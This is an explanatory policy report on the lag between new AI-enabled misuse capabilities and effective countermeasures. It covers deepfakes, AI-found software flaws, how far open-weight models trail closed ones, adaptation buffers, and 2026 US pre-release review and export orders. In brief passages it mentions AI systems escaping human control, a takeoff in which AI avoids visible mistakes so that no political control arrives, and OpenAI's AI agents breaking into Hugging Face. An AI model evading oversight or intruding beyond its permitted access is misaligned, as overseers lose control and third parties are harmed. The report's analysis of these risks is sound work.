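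Money and staff make a large difference to how quickly flaws are fixed. Microsoft multiplied its monthly repairs by fourteen between the spring and October because it owns its products and pays people to fix them. KIberblick searches for flaws with AI, and its staff check every finding and attach a demonstration before a maintainer sees it. They have reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80 per cent of them. These are the site's own figures and the scale is tiny, but they suggest that fewer, better reports lead to more fixes per hour of maintainers' time.

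A released fix protects only those who install it. Many organisations still delay, and old routers may never receive an update. Moody's, the credit rating company, reported in October that organisations typically take three months to patch flaws that attackers already exploit. In June the American cybersecurity agency, CISA, gave federal agencies three days to install fixes for the worst flaws. Private companies have no such deadline. The rule applies when attackers are known to be using a flaw, can automate the attack, can reach the system from the internet and can take full control of it. Agencies must also check for intruders in these cases.

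Installing patches late has also become riskier. In 1988, only a skilled person could find the flaw by studying Berkeley's patch, but a model can now do much of that work.

So far, though, Glasswing's own discoveries have not helped attackers much. VulnCheck traced 442 CVE entries to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two of the flaws, or 0.45 per cent. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) put the share for all AI-discovered flaws at 1 per cent in July. VulnCheck treats the low figure as evidence that the flaws were never very dangerous. It could equally mean that maintainers fixed them in time, and two cases are too few to tell whether the rate is below the usual 1.4 per cent.

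Cisco's researchers expect the number of vulnerability reports to fall once AI has searched the old code. If they are right, the backlog is a temporary result of removing long-standing flaws. That depends on new programs having fewer flaws than the old ones, and on maintainers clearing the backlog before attackers with similar models search the same code.

### Provisional lags

Times in the table start when each capability became available to people who might misuse it. "Open" means that no countermeasure protects most of the people exposed.

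| Capability and start date | First response | Lag | Effective coverage in the United States | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing sexual deepfakes (face-swapping tools, 2017) | Virginia's law, 2019 | 2 years | Take It Down Act, 2025; removal duty, 2026 | 8 to 9 years |
| Making sexual deepfakes (same tools, 2017) | San Francisco sues "nudify" websites, 2024 | 7 years | Open | More than 8 years |
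| Searching linked plate cameras (Flock, 2017) | California's plate-reader law, 2016 | −1 year | Open | More than 8 years |
| Identifying anonymous writers (Staab and colleagues, 2023) | The GDPR in the EU, 2018 | −5 years | Open | More than 2 years |
| Attacking unknown flaws with AI's help (Google's finding, May 2026) | Glasswing, April 2026 | −1 month | Open | More than 6 months |

Only the first row has an end date, and that date reflects the law as written, since nobody has yet measured how many victims get their pictures removed within 48 hours. The lag in that row would shorten to six or seven years if counted from 2019, when DeepNude let people make fake nudes without any skill. Either way, the lag is a small fraction of the time most Americans waited for a right to sue over the misuse of an ordinary photograph.

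Among the open rows, the plate cameras are more worrying than AI-assisted intrusion. The laws on plate cameras came first, as the state wiretapping bans did, but police forces still shared the data for years before anyone enforced those laws. Six months is too soon to call the response to AI-assisted intrusion slow, since home computers went without default protection against worms for about 16 years. The date AI-assisted intrusion began is also uncertain, because Google can report only the attacks it notices.

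The only protection with a fixed future deadline is a 2024 EU directive, which gives member states until June 2027 to make it a crime to share sexual deepfakes without consent.

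## Do the historical delays justify slowing the spread of AI?

The history of late countermeasures can seem like a reason to slow AI down. The argument goes as follows:

1. Countermeasures have often taken years or decades to protect most people.
2. AI capabilities spread within months or a few years.
3. People can suffer serious harm in the meantime.
4. Governments and companies should therefore slow the spread of AI or speed up the defences.

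The first premise is true of effective coverage but not of first responses, which sometimes came within days or even before the capability had spread. It also relies on famous cases, so it leaves out defences that worked without attracting attention.

The second premise is truer of attackers than of institutions, because a thief can use an AI system on the day he gets it, while a hospital may spend years fitting one into its work.

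History supports the third premise only in part. Wiretapping and secret photography mostly harmed people one at a time, and no delay in countering them let an attacker kill thousands at once. The fear that AI will help terrorists attack a power grid therefore needs other evidence. How much the length of a delay matters also depends on the kind of harm. Unlawful wiretaps did more damage with every year they continued, but even a week without a defence may be long enough for a terrorist attack.

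The conclusion needs two further assumptions, that delay is possible and that defenders will use the time. Let D be the number of months people need to build a defence and spread it, and let B be the number of months' warning they get before attackers have the capability. Then:

months of exposure = D − B, or zero if B is larger than D

Delaying the spread of a capability by a month helps exactly as much as having defenses ready a month sooner. But delay also holds back people who would use the capability for good, and governments have to impose it again for each new capability. Engineers who find a faster way to install patches can use it against the next threat too.

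### Toner's adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when people learn that a dangerous AI capability is coming and when it becomes widely available. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she was responding to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, guarding the parameters of powerful models and building safeguards into those models.

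Her objection starts from the observation that training the best model in the world costs more every year, while matching any fixed level of performance costs less. According to *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), training GPT-3 in 2020 took at least $4.6 million of computing, and two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that.

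Suppose a dangerous capability costs $1 billion at first and the cost falls tenfold every two years. After six years it would cost $1 million. A government that wanted to restrict it would have to watch a handful of companies at first, but many thousands of people and firms six years later. The exact rate comes from one example, which is weak evidence, but any steady fall leads to the same problem.

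Toner compares controlling the spread of AI to controlling nuclear weapons in a world where bomb-makers needed less and less uranium. Inspectors could begin by watching enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to investigate anyone with a large garden, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. A permanent ban would become more intrusive and less effective every year. Nuclear weapons have not become easier to make in this way, but Toner writes that an AI task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end laptop only a couple of years later.

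She suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. One is to end it later with limited restrictions, such as keeping the newest models closed for months or years before comparable open ones appear. The other is to start it earlier with better forecasts. For example, AI companies run trials that measure how much their models help people make biological weapons. If a trial shows that a model is close to being useful for this, health agencies can begin stockpiling protective equipment before any terrorist has the model.

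Her proposals for using the time include training the operators of power and water systems, adding new AI abilities to defensive software early, and planning how to recover from a large attack. She offers these as sketches because she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity.

Toner is not confident that this will be enough. If several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval, she doesn't "particularly like our chances". Someone might also discover a technique that makes models already on people's computers much better at hacking, which would leave almost no buffer. She also doesn't think buffers solve the separate problem of AI systems that escape human control, because people have no experience adapting to machines more capable than themselves.

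### How far behind are open-weight models?

The usual way to estimate the buffer is to measure how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones, since no company can monitor or withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

The newest estimate comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 3 December 2026). For each major open-weight release, Raschka counts the days since a publicly available closed model first scored as well on a broad index of tests. The leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, was 64 days behind when its parameters became public on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the gap grows by one day each day until a better open model appears. Several earlier flagship models were between two and six months behind at launch.

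The research group Epoch AI found that the gap in general ability averaged four months from January to May 2026, slightly wider than in October 2025 (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

Estimates for hacking are mostly longer. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, shortly after its release in June 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that it did about as well on 70 short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found no further narrowing in October 2026.

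CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, also judged GLM-5.2 to be about four months behind on hacking but six months behind overall, so which gap is larger can vary. The size of the gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months where the questions are public, and eight to ten months where they are private. Developers can train a model on public questions, on purpose or by accident, so the longer gap may be more accurate.

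These estimates range from about three to ten months. The real buffer may be longer because companies know what their models can do before they release them. It may also be shorter if someone steals a closed model or gets around its safeguards to use it in an attack.

### What could arrive in 6, 12 or 24 months?

The table subtracts three assumed buffers from the time that real countermeasures took. The remainder is how long people would still have been exposed.

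| Countermeasure | Time it took | Exposure with a 6-month buffer | With 12 months | With 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing one serious flaw (Glasswing, spring 2026) | About 2 weeks | None | None | None |
| Emergency trading halts after the "flash crash" of 2010 | 5 weeks | None | None | None |
| Repairing a flaw and installing the repair at a typical organisation | About 3½ months | None | None | None |
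| New York's advertising law, counted from the Roberson ruling | Less than 12 months | Less than 6 months | None | None |
| Automatic AirTag warnings on Android | 27 months | 21 months | 15 months | 3 months |
| Encryption of most desktop browsing, counted from Firesheep | About 76 months | 70 months | 64 months | 52 months |
| Duty to remove sexual deepfakes, counted from the first face-swapping tools | About 102 months | 96 months | 90 months | 78 months |

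A six-month delay is within the range that open-weight models now allow. That would be long enough for a repair or an emergency rule, but not for either of the default protections, tracker warnings and web encryption. Even a two-year delay would have been slightly too short for tracker warnings and would have made little difference to web encryption.

The statutes' delays differ so much because they are measured from different events. New York's legislators acted within a year of a scandal. Congress took eight years to respond to face-swapping tools and made little effort for much of that time. A one-year buffer could therefore be enough to pass a statute, but only if legislators treat a warning as seriously as they usually treat a scandal.

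The table also shows the best case, because it assumes that everyone starts work on the first day of the buffer. In most of the real cases, people started after the harm had begun. If they wait for the first victims again, the buffer won't shorten the exposure, which will last for the whole of D. The repair times are also optimistic because they apply to one flaw, and in 2026 maintainers received thousands of reports at once.

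Delay alone could not have closed the longest gaps. Congress took more than eight years to act on deepfakes, and a delay long enough to cover that gap would have had to keep face-swapping software off the internet the whole time. Open-weight models are months behind the best closed ones, so no plausible restriction lasts that long. The history therefore supports short delays for defences that people can finish quickly, while slower defences have to be built faster.

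### Gwern's five-year takeoff

Gwern's *Regulatory lags for New Technology* argues that politicians take about an election cycle to respond to new technology. An AI "takeoff", the period in which AI rises from roughly human ability to far beyond it, could therefore last five years or more without meaningful political control. People usually call a takeoff fast if it takes days or months, but this longer one would in effect be fast too, especially if the AI avoided any obvious mistakes.

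The remark about mistakes fits the history well, because legislators have usually needed a trigger event, and an AI that caused no visible disaster would not provide one. Protecting most people from misuse of cameras, telephones or commercial spyware also took more than five years, whichever start date one chooses.

But Gwern's estimates come from three rough cases, and they mostly measure how long legislatures took to act. Officials with existing powers can act much faster. According to Raschka's dates, the US government cut off access to an AI model in June 2026, three days after its release. That order lasted less than three weeks, so it shows that a government can react quickly but not that it can stay in control for five years.

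### Avoid, defend, remedy

Bernardi and colleagues offer a way to plan defences against a capability that nobody can keep from spreading. They describe harm from AI as a chain of five steps: somebody develops a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it in a potentially harmful way, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Restrictions on AI models act on the first two steps. What Bernardi and colleagues call adaptation acts on the other three.

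Their examples are mainly about elections and cyberattacks, but the method also works for surveillance. Suppose an abusive man wants to use AI to work out from a photograph where his former partner has moved.

- **Avoid** measures make him less likely to try. The police can enforce stalking laws, so that he expects punishment, and social networks can make it harder for him to reach her pictures.
- **Defend** measures make the attempt fail. Her phone could warn her that a street sign is visible before she posts a picture, or blur the background.
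- **Remedy** measures limit the damage once he has the address. A court can order him to stay away, and a charity or the local council can help her move again.

Most of these measures would also work against a private detective, so they are worth having even if AI turns out to be less dangerous than people expect. They also leave museums free to use the same AI to date and locate old photographs. However, the list does not show which measures are worth the money, and Bernardi and colleagues make no claims about the merits of their examples. Some of the measures also depend on victims taking the right steps, and defences of that kind have usually reached very few people.

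*Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* uses road safety as a precedent. Road deaths began to fall around 1970, even though the number of vehicles kept growing, because of seat belts, crumple zones, speed limits and increasing disapproval of drink-driving. The precedent is encouraging about what adaptation can achieve, but the adaptation was slow. By then, cars had been common in the United States for about half a century, and a great many people had died on the roads.

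### The case against slowing AI

The best-known case against slowing AI is *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. Researchers can improve AI methods quickly, but companies then have to build products and people have to change how they work.

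Factories gained little from electric motors for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first power station, until owners redesigned the factories around production lines. Safety concerns also slow adoption. One tool for detecting sepsis did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals, and such failures make doctors cautious. If institutions already slow AI down this much, society has time to adapt and governments do not need to impose a delay.

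This argument is good for jobs and hospitals but poor for crime. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this in a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute), where they write that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption".

Their case against restrictions therefore depends on other reasons. They think adversaries can match the best models within months, so a government that wanted to keep dangerous AI rare would have to control open-weight releases, then ordinary access to closed models, and perhaps what researchers publish. These controls would also depend on a single barrier, which would fail if somebody found a much cheaper way to train models. A society that had relied on it would then have few other defences. Restrictions could also leave most software dependent on a few companies' models,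 so that attackers could exploit one flaw everywhere, as worms did with Windows in the 2000s.

"AI as Normal Technology" favors resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, over slowing the spread of AI. Its main example is the fuzzer, a program that feeds odd inputs to software until the software fails. Fuzzers have long found flaws on a scale that no human can match, and anyone can download one. They helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders had better access to the software they were testing. Governments did not need to restrict the tools.

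The example is only partly reassuring. After a fuzzer finds a crash, a skilled person has to turn it into an attack, but AI models can now do some of that work. Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge that there was a time in the early internet when 15-year-olds could bring down major websites, and that government action might have reduced the damage.

Withholding AI can also hurt the people who need it for defence. When OpenAI's AI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the platform used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics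 in a week, which a hospital can't do. Both may be right, because Hugging Face, unlike most hospitals, employs many AI engineers.

Some people who reject the comparison between AI and electricity still oppose a general slowdown. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that gradual early effects do not prove that AI resembles earlier inventions. But it concludes that defenders must not slow down while their adversaries speed up.

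AI may also shorten D by itself, as Microsoft's surge in repairs suggests. It helps less with steps that need human agreement. For example, it can draft a bill in a minute, but legislators still have to vote on it.

In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organisation to study how societies can adapt in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They now stress that AI is transformative and that its abilities will keep improving quickly, but they still expect the speed of its effects to depend on how fast people and organisations change. They call resilience the most neglected defence. They reject both the view that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle and the view that technology must always fit existing institutions. They also concede that slowing change "can buy valuable time".

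Kapoor and Narayanan, like Toner, accept short delays, reject permanent restrictions on what AI can do, and want governments to prepare. Whether governments will prepare is a harder question. Resilience needs new laws, money and cooperation between agencies, and they admit that the US federal government is not known for being good at these. The history of wiretapping and privacy law offers plenty of evidence for this. Kapoor and Narayanan respond that restrictions do not avoid the problem, because the same agencies would still have to act after a delay of a few months.

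### Early access and government review in 2026

In 2026 companies and the US government tried several kinds of delay. Anthropic went first, on 7 April, by giving defenders early access through Project Glasswing. About nine weeks later it released Fable 5, which the Brennan Center (2026) describes as the publicly accessible version of a model called Mythos 5.

The government's own scheme began on 2 June, when President Trump signed an executive order on the most capable models. The order invites companies to let the government examine these models for up to 30 days before release, according to the Al Habtoor Research Centre. It also sets up a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can work together on software flaws, according to Just Security. Both parts are voluntary, and the order explicitly creates no licensing requirement.

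Thirty days of government review could give software makers enough time to repair a serious flaw, judging by Glasswing's average of two weeks in the spring. But organisations typically take three months to install a repair, so most customers would still be exposed when the model came out unless the company delayed the release further.

The voluntary approach lasted ten days, until 12 June, when the government used its export powers to order Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic said it could be sure of complying only by disabling both models for every customer. Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*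 (2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after reviewing the national security concerns. Anthropic said it would begin restoring access on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

OpenAI agreed to release its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes the company as saying it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default". RANE also warns that the restrictions could help Chinese competitors.

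Think tanks that often disagree about regulation described the result in similar terms. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls it an involuntary system of preapproval, and the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says it is voluntary "in name only". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* goes further and suspects that the government was less worried about the model than eager to punish Anthropic, with which it had been feuding over military uses of AI. People outside the government could not easily check this guess about motives, because officials had published no standard that Fable 5 had failed.

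The rules are still hard to check. The administration reportedly finished a framework for pre-release access in early August but did not publish it. The Next Web reports that the framework does not yet cover open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw after release.

The June order was badly designed for lengthening the buffer. It took the models away from defenders as well as attackers, and nobody knew how long it would last, so security teams could not plan around it. It also did not delay the end of the buffer, when anyone can download a comparable model. On 4 November, less than five months after Fable 5 first appeared, anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored higher than Fable 5 on the index that Raschka uses. That index measures general ability, though, and Kimi may well be worse at hacking.

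### Did anyone use the extra time?

The best evidence that defenders used their time comes from Microsoft, which had early access as a Glasswing partner. By October it was fixing many times more flaws a month than in the spring. Other AI tools were improving too, so Glasswing doesn't explain the whole increase.

Open-source projects benefited less. By early November, almost seven months after Glasswing began, their maintainers had fixed only about an eighth of the flaws reported to them. If open-weight models trail Mythos by the six or seven months that Barry found in October, an equivalent that anyone can download was due around then. It may take longer, since AISI cautions that its estimates do not predict whether open models will repeat the unusually large jump Mythos made in April.

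More delay would have helped these maintainers only slowly, because clearing the backlog at their autumn pace would take years. Paying more people to check the reports would shorten D at once, without keeping a model from anyone.
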